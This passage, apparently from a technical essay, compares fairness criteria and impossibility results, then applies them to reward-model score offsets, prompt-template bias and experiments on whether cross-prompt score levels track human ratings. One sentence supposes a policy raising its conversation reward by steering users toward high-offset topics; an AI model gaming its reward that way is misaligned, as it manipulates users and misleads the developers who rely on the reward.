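At least one group must have an error rate of at least half the gap. If the approval rates may differ by up to $\delta$, the same steps give a lower bound of $|p_a - p_b| - \delta$ on the sum of the two error rates. Approving 50 percent of northerners and 40 percent of southerners would still produce error rates that sum to at least 20 percent.

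*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of the bound for models that first convert their input into an internal representation. If that representation has the same distribution in both groups, no classifier built on it can get its error below the bound. Better training data doesn't help, because the constraint itself causes these errors.

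The bound applies to reward models when developers use one cutoff for a pool of responses. Suppose 60 percent of the coding answers and 30 percent of the safety answers in the pool are good enough to train on. If the scores have the same distribution in both categories, any cutoff keeps the same share of each, so the two categories' error rates must sum to at least 30 percent. This assumes that "good enough" means the same thing for both kinds of answer, because otherwise the base rates can't be compared.

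### Criteria that allow a perfect predictor

Hardt and colleagues propose a criterion that takes the true outcome into account. Write $Y$ for the true outcome (1 if the person would repay), $\hat{Y}$ for the decision (1 if the bank approves) and $A$ for the group. Equalized odds requires that, for $y = 0$ and $y = 1$,

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a,\, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b,\, Y=y).$$

Among people who would repay, both groups must have the same chance of getting a loan, and the same must hold among people who would default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires this only for people who would repay.

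The bank that picks southerners at random fails both tests, because it approves 75 percent of reliable northerners (45 of 60) but only 45 percent of reliable southerners. A bank that makes the fewest possible errors under demographic parity also fails, but it favors southerners. It approves 75 percent of reliable northerners and every reliable southerner, plus 15 of the 70 southerners who will default. The perfect bank passes, since it approves everyone who would repay and nobody else.

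Calibration is a requirement on scores that estimate probabilities. A score $R$ is calibrated within groups if, for every group $a$ and every value $v$,

$$P(Y=1 \mid R=v,\, A=a) = v.$$

Calibration requires that 70 percent of applicants with a score of 0.7 repay, whichever part of the city they come from. A perfect predictor is calibrated and gives only scores of 0 and 1. But like demographic parity, calibration doesn't guarantee that a bank assesses applicants carefully. If 60 percent of northerners and 30 percent of southerners repay, the bank could give every northerner a score of 0.6 and every southerner 0.3 without reading any applications, and the scores would be calibrated.

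Conditional parity, which Choi and colleagues use for reward models, is demographic parity within each level of a legitimate factor $E$:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a,\, E=e) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b,\, E=e) \quad \text{for every } e.$$

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Does a perfect predictor satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approval rate | Only if base rates are equal |
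| Conditional parity | Approval rate among people alike in the legitimate factor | Only if base rates are equal among those people |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rate among people who would repay | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Approval rates among people who would repay and among people who would not | Yes |
| Calibration | Share who repay at each score | Yes |

Hardt and colleagues compared some of these rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender who makes money on people with at least an 82 percent chance of not defaulting and calculated the highest profit under each rule. With one cutoff for all races, the lender keeps 99.3 percent of the maximum profit. It keeps 92.8 percent under equal opportunity, 80.2 percent under equalized odds and 69.8 percent under demographic parity.

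Profit doesn't measure fairness, but the same data also show who gets loans. With a single cutoff, Black applicants who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than white or Asian ones. Demographic parity reversed this imbalance. Equalized odds avoids it, but the lender has to classify every group only as accurately as the group whose scores predict least well. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the lender then bears the cost of bad predictions and has a reason to improve them.

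### Why no imperfect score meets every criterion

In 2016 a dispute broke out over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists found that it wrongly labeled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Other analysts replied that its scores were about equally well calibrated for both groups. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that both sides could be right, and that such conflicts are almost unavoidable when base rates differ between groups.

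"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" shows that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The first condition is that the score is calibrated within each group. The second is that people with a positive outcome get the same average score in each group, and the third is that people with a negative outcome do too. The paper calls the last two conditions balance, and they are a version of equalized odds for scores.

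The proof fits the loan example. Let $x$ be the average score of people who would default and $y$ the average score of people who would repay. Balance makes $x$ and $y$ the same in the north and the south. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

$$0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3.$$

The only solution is $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, which means perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

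Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration and balance. Parity requires equal average scores, but calibrated scores average 0.6 in the north and 0.3 in the south. Balanced scores have different averages too, unless people who would repay score no higher on average than people who would default. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, reach the same conclusion for yes-or-no decisions. Their mortgage example has base rates of 33 and 10 percent, and a classifier that approves 30 percent of those who would repay and 30 percent of those who would not, in both groups. It satisfies parity and equalized odds, but its approvals don't depend on whether applicants would repay. They recommend that anyone who plans to enforce parity check the base rates first.

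The theorem also makes bias in rewards harder to identify. Suppose a calibrated reward model can't always tell good answers from bad ones, and a smaller share of the answers in one category are good. The model will usually score good answers in that category lower than equally good answers elsewhere, because the category is evidence about quality. This gap is unfair by the standard of equalized odds, but removing it would make the scores less accurate as probabilities.

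### Explained and unexplained gaps

An employer may hire fewer women than men because of discrimination, or because fewer of the women who apply have the required degree, or both. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, split the total gap into a part that a legitimate factor explains and a remainder:

$$D_{\text{all}} = D_{\text{expl}} + D_{\text{bad}}, \qquad D_{\text{expl}} = \sum_e \big[P(e \mid \text{men}) - P(e \mid \text{women})\big]\,P^*(e).$$

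Here $e$ is a value of the factor, such as one program at a university, and $P^*(e)$ is the admission rate program $e$ would have if it treated men and women alike.

In the main example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a fictional university. Eight hundred of the women choose medicine and 200 choose computer science. The numbers are reversed for the men.

| Program | Women admitted | Men admitted | Rate under equal treatment |
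|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| Computer science | 35% | 45% | 40% |
| Overall | 19% | 41% | |

The total gap is 22 points. If both programs used the rates in the last column, men's overall rate would be 36 percent and women's 24 percent, so 12 points come from the choice of program and the other 10 from discrimination. Forcing the overall rates to be equal would overcorrect, giving women an advantage of about 12 points within each program.

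This calculation depends on the admission rate assumed under equal treatment. Žliobaitė and colleagues use the midpoint of the men's and women's rates. Using each program's actual overall rate instead, 17 percent for medicine and 43 percent for computer science, would raise the explained part of the gap to 15.6 points and lower the discrimination to 6.4. They reject this option because it makes medicine look more selective than it is. Medicine's overall rate is low partly because the program discriminates against women, who make up most of its applicants. A factor that seems to explain a gap can therefore contain some of the bias itself.

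They tested the idea on the Adult dataset, which records the incomes of Americans. Existing methods equalized men's and women's overall rates but produced reverse discrimination among people with the same marital status and, to a lesser degree, among people of similar age or working hours. Hiding gender from the classifier didn't work either, because other attributes revealed it.

The same dataset shows how easy it is to overstate how much of an income gap an attribute justifies. Men in it worked 42.4 hours a week on average and women 36.4, which Žliobaitė and colleagues offer as a reason not to equalize their incomes. But the men earned almost three times as much, so the difference in hours can't account for most of the gap. Whether someone is listed as a husband or a wife explains a great deal of it, but only because that attribute is nearly the same as gender. Žliobaitė and colleagues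 say there is no objective truth about which attributes count as explanations, and leave the choice to the law or to experts. *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification* (Kamiran and Žliobaitė, 2013) makes the same assumption.

### Berkeley and the choice of department

The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* reports that 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and that Berkeley admitted 44 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women. The table covers the six largest majors.

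| Major | Applicants | Women among applicants | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 585 | 4% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 918 | 65% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 792 | 47% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 584 | 67% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 714 | 48% | 6% | 7% |

About half of the men who applied to these six majors chose A or B, which admitted most applicants, but only 7 percent of the women did. The raw admission rates for the six majors were about 45 percent for men and 30 percent for women. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* recalculates the rates as if men and women had applied to each major in the same proportions, and gets 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women. Nearly all of the women's four-point advantage comes from major A, where only 108 women applied. In the other five majors, the differences are five points or less and roughly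 cancel out.

In the original 1975 analysis, the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues concluded that the admissions committees had been quite fair overall. Zeitler recounts in *Causality, AI and Ethics* that they compared the process to a fishnet with two sizes of mesh. If the fish are all the same size, those that swim toward the finer mesh are less likely to get through.

Whether department is a legitimate factor depends on whose conduct is being judged. It is a reasonable factor for judging a committee that can only choose among its own applicants, but a doubtful one for judging the university or the school system. Bickel and his colleagues attributed the imbalance to earlier stages of education, which had steered women toward crowded and poorly funded fields. The university also decides how many places and how much money each department gets. If it gave fewer places to fields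 because women favored them, conditioning on department would correctly clear the committees but hide the university's discrimination.

More admissions data of the same kind wouldn't settle this. The World Economics Association's *Simpson's Paradox* describes other causal structures for the Berkeley case that lead to very different conclusions from Bickel's. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) presents two causal diagrams that produce identical data but support different judgments about fairness.

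Hardt and colleagues prove a general result of this kind with two imaginary lenders. One adjusts its scores according to applicants' race, because race is correlated with repayment. The other uses only income, which directly affects repayment and happens to be correlated with race. Many people would object only to the first lender. Yet race, repayment and the best possible score have the same joint distribution in both cases, so no test that uses only those three, including demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration, can tell the lenders apart.

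Likewise, a table of reward scores, task categories and quality labels could look identical whether the reward model reacts to the category itself or to features that make answers good and are more common in one category. Telling these apart requires knowing what the model responds to, for example from experiments that change one feature of a text at a time.

### When equal shares are defensible

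Much of the case against parity relies on $Y$, the true outcome, but defenders of parity can reply that nobody observes $Y$ directly. Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, in *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016), distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as ability, from the data used to measure them, such as test scores. Critics of parity tend to assume that the data reflect those qualities faithfully, which Friedler and her colleagues call "what you see is what you get". Defenders may assume instead that "we're all equal", so that any gap between groups in the data comes from distortion. Whether parity introduces errors or corrects them depends on which assumption is true. According to Kleinberg and colleagues' summary of the paper's result, no mechanism can be fair under both.

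Data do sometimes mislead in this way. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes an admissions system at St. George's, a London medical school, that its designers built from records of earlier human decisions. Reviewers had rejected applications with language mistakes, which were more common among non-native speakers, and the system learned to mark applicants down for their race, birthplace and address. It continued to do so after non-native speakers' English had improved. Such a system could look accurate and satisfy equalized odds when measured against the old decisions. The paper also mentions a tool that screens families for child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where people report non-white families to the hotline much more often than white ones.

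Demographic parity is the right correction for faulty labels only if the true gap between groups is zero. Bargh and colleagues say many legal and professional frameworks use parity because it doesn't need labels, so bad labels can't corrupt it. This reasoning also applies to reward models, since the people who supplied the preferences may undervalue some kind of answer. But faulty labels show only that the measured gap is wrong, and the true gap might be smaller, larger or zero.

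A second defense is that the measured difference is real but results from past injustice. Dwork and colleagues describe one philosophy of affirmative action, on which current qualifications understate the potential of people who had unequal access to resources. The strongest members of a disadvantaged group should then count as similar to the strongest members of other groups, even if their records look weaker. This argument is good when a university is choosing students to teach, but weaker when a hospital needs a surgeon immediately. It has little force for kinds of prompt, such as cooking questions, because past injustice does not explain the differences between them.

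*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) connects these disagreements to political philosophy by showing that demographic parity, equalized odds and several other criteria are special cases of equality of opportunity, the principle that people's prospects shouldn't depend on irrelevant characteristics. Equalized odds allows decision rates to differ between groups when their true outcomes differ, but demographic parity does not. Someone who thinks the outcome itself reflects unequal chances therefore has a reason to prefer parity. The impossibility theorems can't refute that view, because they don't establish which condition to give up.

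Finally, equal shares can be a goal in themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues note that parity is sometimes a central aim and sometimes a legal requirement. Under the 80 percent rule in American law, selecting one group at less than four-fifths of another group's rate can count as evidence of discrimination. Equal shares can also protect people from abuse. Dwork and colleagues imagine a lender who shows one ad to people with good credit and another to people with poor credit, who include most members of a minority. A lender who dislikes the minority could drive nearly all of them away by making the second ad hostile, while keeping most other customers and still treating people with similar credit alike. Demographic parity would prevent this. A difference in base rates is no objection to equal shares as a goal, but the error bound still gives the minimum loss of accuracy.

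## The view that score levels across prompts have no meaning

Two reward models can learn from the same preference pairs, fit them equally well and rank the answers to every prompt identically, yet have opposite gaps between task categories. One can score coding answers three points above safety answers while the other scores them three points below. On the third view of reward gaps, training on preference pairs doesn't determine this gap, so the gap reflects neither quality nor bias.

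### What preference pairs leave undetermined

Let $f(x)$ be any function of the prompt, such as one that equals 2.9 for red-teaming prompts and 0 for all others. Add it to a reward model's scores to get $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + f(x) - r(x,y_2) - f(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on this difference, so $r$ and $r'$ have the same loss on every pair. The difference also keeps its sign, so every within-prompt ranking stays the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two such reward functions equivalent and proves the same result for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings of several responses.

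Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the offset cancels in each one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, and not treat its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

The problem shows up when developers combine several reward models. To guard against one model's mistakes, they may score each response with all of them and keep the lowest score. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that the minimum and the median are meaningless if the models have different offsets. Suppose one model gives two answers 5 and 4, and another gives them −2 and −1. The second model's scores are always the lowest, so it decides the ranking alone. The paper's remedy adds a small penalty to the training loss,

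$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r)\big)^2,$$

which pulls the two scores in each pair toward an average of zero. Scores of 5 and 4 would become roughly 0.5 and −0.5. This makes the models comparable with each other, but it does so by convention. A pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones both end up centered on zero.

The proof shows only that the loss does not require score gaps between prompts to mean anything, and a reward model may still learn more than the loss requires. The model computes all its scores with the same weights, so if it learns from pairs that factual errors lower a score, it may give error-filled answers low scores on every prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's finding that raw score levels carry some information about human ratings fits this explanation.

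### Why the offset cancels in the best policy

Rafailov and colleagues derive the policy that exactly maximizes the usual reinforcement learning objective, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The normalizing constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this policy is the best, rewrite the objective for a single prompt as

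$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Now add the offset. Every term in the numerator gains the factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, and so does every term in the sum $Z(x)$:

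$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, e^{f(x)/\beta}}{Z(x)\, e^{f(x)/\beta}} = \pi^*(y \mid x).$$

For example, suppose the starting policy gives two responses to a red-teaming prompt equally often, and they score −4.15 and −5.23, the averages for preferred and rejected responses in the harmless part of HH-RLHF. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the first response 75 percent of the time. Adding 2.9 to both scores brings them close to the levels in the helpful part but does not change this percentage.

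The formula assumes that a policy can set its probabilities for each prompt separately, which a real network can't do exactly. But the offset adds the same constant to every policy's objective, so it doesn't change which policy is best among those a given network can represent.

Both arguments hold only if the policy can't influence which prompts it gets. This is true when training consists of single replies to a fixed set of prompts. In a long conversation, each new prompt includes the assistant's earlier replies, so a policy rewarded for the conversation's total score could raise that score by steering users toward topics with high offsets.

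### Do higher helpfulness scores make a policy neglect harmlessness?

Centering each category's HH-RLHF scores would remove the whole 2.9-point gap and leave the best policy unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues claim that the unequal scores make a policy neglect harmlessness, but this is false for the exact optimum of reinforcement learning.

The policy depends on score differences within each prompt. With $\beta = 1$, the average harmless margin of 1.08 multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 2.9, and the average helpful margin of 0.87 multiplies them by 2.4. By this rough calculation, the ordinary reward model shifts the policy slightly more toward harmlessness than toward helpfulness.

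A difference in spread would be a better reason to worry. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all scores by a number has the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\beta$ by that number. If the margins on helpful prompts were twice as large, the policy would move further from its starting point on those prompts. This could happen even if the two categories had equal average scores.

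Ouyang and colleagues' policy experiments can't settle the question, because they used DPO, whose implied reward has no free offset. That reward comes from the policy's probabilities, which must sum to one. Adding 2.9 to the implied reward of every response to a prompt would make the probabilities sum to $e^{2.9/\beta}$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that exactly one reward function in each family of equivalent ones meets this requirement.

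### How offsets can still affect a policy

Suppose developers pool the HH-RLHF responses across prompts and keep those that score above −3. This cutoff keeps the typical response to a helpfulness prompt, even if people rejected it, and removes the typical response to a harmlessness prompt, even if people preferred it. The remaining data would contain few good replies to red-teaming prompts, so a policy trained on it might well neglect harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues' claim is therefore plausible for rejection sampling with a shared cutoff, but not for rejection sampling that keeps the best response to each prompt.

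A company might show an answer only if it scores above a fixed threshold, and otherwise send the question to a larger model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley-Terry score doesn't represent the probability that a response is correct, so such uses need a calibration step to turn scores into probabilities. Thresholds can also transfer badly between datasets. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds to keep 30 percent of the responses in one part of a dataset, the thresholds for five of six reward models kept 46 to 60 percent in its successor.

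**Normalization over mixed batches.** Some training runs "whiten" rewards by subtracting the average of a batch and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose half of a batch is helpful data and half is harmless data, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are 2.9 points apart. The standard deviation of the whole batch is then

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1.45^2} \approx 1.76.$$

Dividing by 1.76 shrinks every margin by 43 percent. If the penalty for drift stays the same, this is the same as raising $\beta$ by 76 percent. The policy learns less from its rewards, equally in both categories. The scale also changes from batch to batch if the mix of prompts does.

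**One network for all prompts.** An offset doesn't change the best policy, but it can make that policy harder to find. Suppose a policy gives answers A and B equally often, and A scores 1 and B scores 0. A basic policy-gradient algorithm samples one answer and changes the log-odds of A by the answer's score times 0.5 if it sampled A, or times −0.5 if it sampled B. (A learning rate scales these changes.)

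| Offset | Change after sampling A | Change after sampling B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 10 | +5.5 | −5 | +0.25 |
| −10 | −4.5 | +5 | +0.25 |

The average change is the same whatever the offset, but an offset of 10 makes the individual changes about 20 times as noisy. The policy uses the same weights for all prompts, so noise from red-teaming prompts can also disturb its answers about cooking. Rafailov and colleagues warn that training can become unstable without a term that normalizes the reward for each prompt.

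Developers therefore subtract an estimate of the prompt's expected reward. They can train a second network to predict it, which is difficult, or use the score of a human-written answer. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, uses the average score of several responses to the same prompt. If the estimates are worse for one category, the policy may learn that category less well. But this could happen to the high-scoring category as easily as to the low-scoring one, so it doesn't support the prediction that harmlessness will suffer.

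### Why length doesn't cancel

An offset cancels because every response to the prompt gets the same amount. But a bonus for length raises long answers relative to short ones, so it can change both the rankings and the best policy. The same is true of bonuses for flattery, bullet points, a confident tone and anything else that varies among responses to one prompt.

Some features act as offsets in the training data but not later. Suppose a dataset has French prompts with only French responses, and a reward model adds a point for French text. The extra point cancels in every training pair, so training doesn't correct it. When the policy later produces both English and French replies to one prompt, the French replies get an extra point unrelated to their quality.

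### Prompt-template bias

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this problem for the format of a response. They noticed that commercial models trained with human feedback came to prefer one format, whatever users asked for. They explain that a reward model reads the prompt and the response as one text. If every training response to a request for a technical article is a technical article, the model can attach an offset to the combination of request and format. During reinforcement learning, the policy may write a technical article when someone asked for an advertisement, and the article may still get a high score because of that offset.

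The dataset built for this study contains 50,000 prompt-response pairs with 20 requested formats. An ordinary reward model trained on it gave technical articles much higher scores than other formats. In one example, a user asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. The ordinary model gives a technical article −3.01 and an advertisement −3.15, so the wrong format scores slightly higher.

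Their method, Prompt Bias Calibration, adds an output layer that reads the prompt and predicts an offset $C$. It also adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\big(r(x,y_c) - C\big)^2 + \big(r(x,y_r) - C\big)^2.$$

During reinforcement learning, the policy receives $r - C$ as its reward. After this change, the advertisement scores −4.19 and the technical article −5.76.

Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7b with several reward models. ODIN is an existing method that separates length from quality, and the last row shows their own correction for both length and format. The first four columns show results on tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and truthfulness, and MT-Bench measures the quality of conversations.

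| Reward model | MMLU | DROP | BBH | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.82 | 29.53 | 31.65 | 36.57 | 3.09 |
| Prompt Bias Calibration | 43.84 | 31.61 | 30.99 | 38.50 | 2.98 |
| ODIN | 42.29 | 29.82 | 32.01 | 39.43 | 3.12 |
| ODIN with Prompt Bias Calibration | 45.56 | 32.04 | 31.32 | 40.80 | 3.21 |
| Combined correction | 45.94 | 31.57 | 32.04 | 38.75 | 3.67 |

Prompt Bias Calibration alone gives mixed results, but the combined correction does clearly better than the ordinary model. If offsets cancel in theory, it is unclear why subtracting one would help.

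The subtraction most likely didn't change the rankings. The layer that predicts $C$ takes only the prompt as input, so subtracting $C$ lowers the score of every response to that prompt by the same amount and can't move the advertisement above the technical article. The penalty can change the rankings because it affects how the reward model learns. When $C$ equals the average of the two scores, the penalty equals half the squared margin, so it discourages large margins. It doesn't determine score levels, since adding the same offset to both scores and to $C$ leaves it unchanged.

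The reward model's accuracy also suggests that the penalty is the cause. On a benchmark that ranks responses to the same prompt, Prompt Bias Calibration alone lowered accuracy on chat questions from 89.7 to 74.0 percent. A prompt offset could not have done this, because it shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the added constraints reduce accuracy.

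The subtraction may still have helped by reducing noise in reinforcement learning, a benefit Wang and colleagues list. They could have tested this by training one policy with only the penalty and another with only the subtraction. Without those runs, the gains are compatible with the invariance proofs and don't show that unequal levels harmed the policy.

Prompt-template bias suggests a better version of Ouyang and colleagues' argument. A reward model might learn from helpful conversations that detailed, cooperative answers deserve high scores, and then overrate a detailed answer to a request for help with a crime. HH-RLHF gives some protection, because its red-teaming pairs show which of two replies people considered more harmful. The average scores of the two prompt categories wouldn't reveal the problem, but developers could test for it by scoring a cooperative answer and a refusal to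 the same harmful request.

### What would give levels a meaning

Absolute ratings are the most direct solution. Suppose $n$ responses to a prompt have scores $r_j$ and human ratings $h_j$, and write $e_j = r_j - h_j$ for the errors. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the average squared error into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar{e})^2 + (\bar{r} - \bar{h})^2.$$

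An offset changes only the last term, which is the squared gap between the average score and the average rating. If two answers have ratings of 4 and 2 but scores of 1 and −1, the margin is correct, and the Bradley-Terry loss is the same as it would be for scores of 4 and 2. The squared error is 9, however, and training on ratings would push both scores up by 3. Score levels trained this way are only as comparable across prompts as the ratings are. If raters are stricter about safety answers than about recipes, the scores will show the same difference.

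Developers can also ask people to compare responses to different prompts. The Bradley-Terry model has long served to rank sports teams, where any team can play any other, and Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that nothing in the theory restricts comparisons to one prompt. With an offset, the score difference between responses to two prompts is

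$$r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2) + f(x_1) - f(x_2).$$

The offsets now cancel only if they are equal. If enough comparisons link the prompts, the data determine all the scores up to a single constant shared by every prompt.

Sun and colleagues mainly wanted more accurate labels. People make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more in quality, and responses to different prompts usually differ more than responses to the same one. In one of their examples, labelers choose correctly 67.5 percent of the time when comparing responses to the same prompt. If average quality varies as much between prompts as quality does within them, the same calculation gives 72.5 percent for comparisons across prompts.

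Sun and colleagues tested this with answers from six language models to the helpful and harmless prompts of HH-RLHF. They used an existing reward model in place of a human labeler and added random errors to its labels. They then trained new reward models on 40,000 comparisons, either between answers to the same prompt or between answers to different prompts, and measured how well each model picked the best of 500 answers to a prompt. Comparisons across prompts gave better results. The advantage was largest when the two answers to each prompt were similar in quality, and it mostly disappeared when they were the best and worst of ten.

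Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change which answer ranks highest, so this test shows that the comparisons improved rankings within prompts, but it can't show that the score levels became meaningful. The simulated labeler also assumed that responses to different prompts can be compared, because it already had a score for every response. Sun and colleagues ran the helpful and harmless data separately, so the labeler never compared responses across the two sets, such as a recipe with a refusal.

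Later work on comparing scores across prompts has also used absolute labels. WildReward, a 2026 reward model, learns from signs of user satisfaction in real conversations. Satisfaction gives different tasks a common scale, but a user may be dissatisfied with a very good answer if it refuses a harmful request. Comparing responses across prompts also requires choosing a standard. Judging them by user satisfaction could favor the recipe, while judging them by how close they are to the best possible reply could favor the refusal.

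## Do score differences between prompts follow human ratings?

Suppose a developer has two answers to each of two prompts and wants to keep the best two of the four as training data. The answers to prompt A have quality 4 and 3, the answers to prompt B have quality 2 and 1, and the reward model's scores equal these numbers. Selecting by raw score keeps both answers to A, with an average quality of 3.5. Centering turns each prompt's scores into 0.5 and −0.5, so the developer keeps the better answer to each prompt, and the average quality falls to 3.0.

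Now suppose the answers to B are as good as the answers to A, but the reward model still scores them 2 and 1. Selecting by raw score again keeps both answers to A and gets 3.5, while centering keeps the better answer to each prompt and gets 4.0.

Score differences that reflect quality look the same as those that reflect bias, so only independent quality labels can show whether centering would help. The proof that preference pairs leave offsets undetermined is consistent with both explanations. Ouyang and colleagues' data selection experiment can't distinguish between them, because it involved choosing among answers to the same prompt.

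### Selecting responses with and without score levels

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed Poolwise to measure whether score differences between prompts follow quality. It takes a pool of responses to many prompts, a score for each response, and quality labels that don't come from the reward model. It keeps the highest-scoring responses, a fixed share of the pool (30 percent in the main tests), and reports their average quality. Accuracy at ranking responses to the same prompt is a separate result.

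The main pool comes from *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), an NVIDIA dataset in which a language model wrote four responses to each prompt and annotators rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Poolwise uses 378 of the prompts, which have 1,512 responses, and keeps 454 of them. Keeping responses at random gives an average rating of 2.83, and keeping the ones with the highest human ratings gives 3.73.

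Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six reward models with seven to eight billion parameters. To center the scores, they used two small language models to generate twelve reference responses to each prompt, then subtracted the average score of these responses from the score of each rated response. The last two columns show the average ratings of the responses that centering removed from the selection and of their replacements.

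| Reward model | Trained on | Raw | Centered | Share replaced | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | Pairs | 3.27 | 2.94 | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | Pairs | 3.24 | 2.98 | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 |
| Tulu-3 | Pairs | 3.20 | 3.06 | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | 3.20 | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 |
| URM | Ratings | 3.28 | 3.13 | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 |
| DPA-Mistral | Ratings | 3.31 | 3.25 | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 |

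Centering lowered the average rating for all six models, and all six 95 percent intervals exclude zero. It didn't change any ranking within a prompt, so the whole loss comes from changing how many responses were kept for each prompt. For Skywork-V2-Qwen3, selecting by raw score beat random selection by 0.44 points, and selecting by centered score beat it by 0.11. About three quarters of the gain therefore depended on score differences between prompts, compared with about one seventh for DPA-Mistral.

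This is strong evidence that score levels across prompts have some meaning. The two largest losses were in models trained on pairs, even though their training objective doesn't determine the levels. ArmoRM and DPA-Mistral were trained on data that included HelpSteer ratings, which may have made their levels look more accurate than they would on new data. But Tulu-3 wasn't trained on those ratings and still lost 0.15 points.

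The loss appeared at every cutoff from 10 to 70 percent of the pool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried subtracting only a fraction of the reference average, choosing the best fraction on half of the prompts and testing it on the other half. The best fraction was zero for every model, except in one half of the data for Tulu-3, where it was 0.1. A more flexible approach predicts the rating from the raw score $r$ and the reference average $\mu$:

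$$\hat{u} = a + b_W\,(r - \mu) + b_B\,\mu.$$

Setting $b_B = 0$ is the same as centering, and setting $b_B = b_W$ gives the same selection as the raw score. Fitting both weights to human ratings changed the average rating by between −0.011 and +0.018 compared with raw scores, which isn't a clear improvement.

Raw score levels are still far from perfect for comparing prompts. Choosing the ideal number of responses from each prompt, while keeping each model's rankings within prompts, would raise the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings as well would add less than 0.06. Since only one annotator rated each response, part of this possible gain is rating noise that no reward model could predict. But on these data, reward models have much more room to improve at comparing prompts than at ranking responses within them.

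The size of the loss depends on the reference responses. With six references from Phi-3.5-mini, a third language model, the loss fell from 0.33 to 0.26 points for Skywork-V2-Qwen3 and to 0.02 for DPA-Mistral, a loss small enough to be chance. A reference average measures how well particular language models do on a prompt, as judged by the reward model, so subtracting it removes real differences in difficulty along with any arbitrary offset.

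Noise in the average also contributes to the loss. Centering on one other rated response to the same prompt led to a loss of 0.19 to 0.30 points, compared with 0.14 to 0.21 when centering on three. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that a loss of 0.10 to 0.17 points would remain with an unlimited number of responses.

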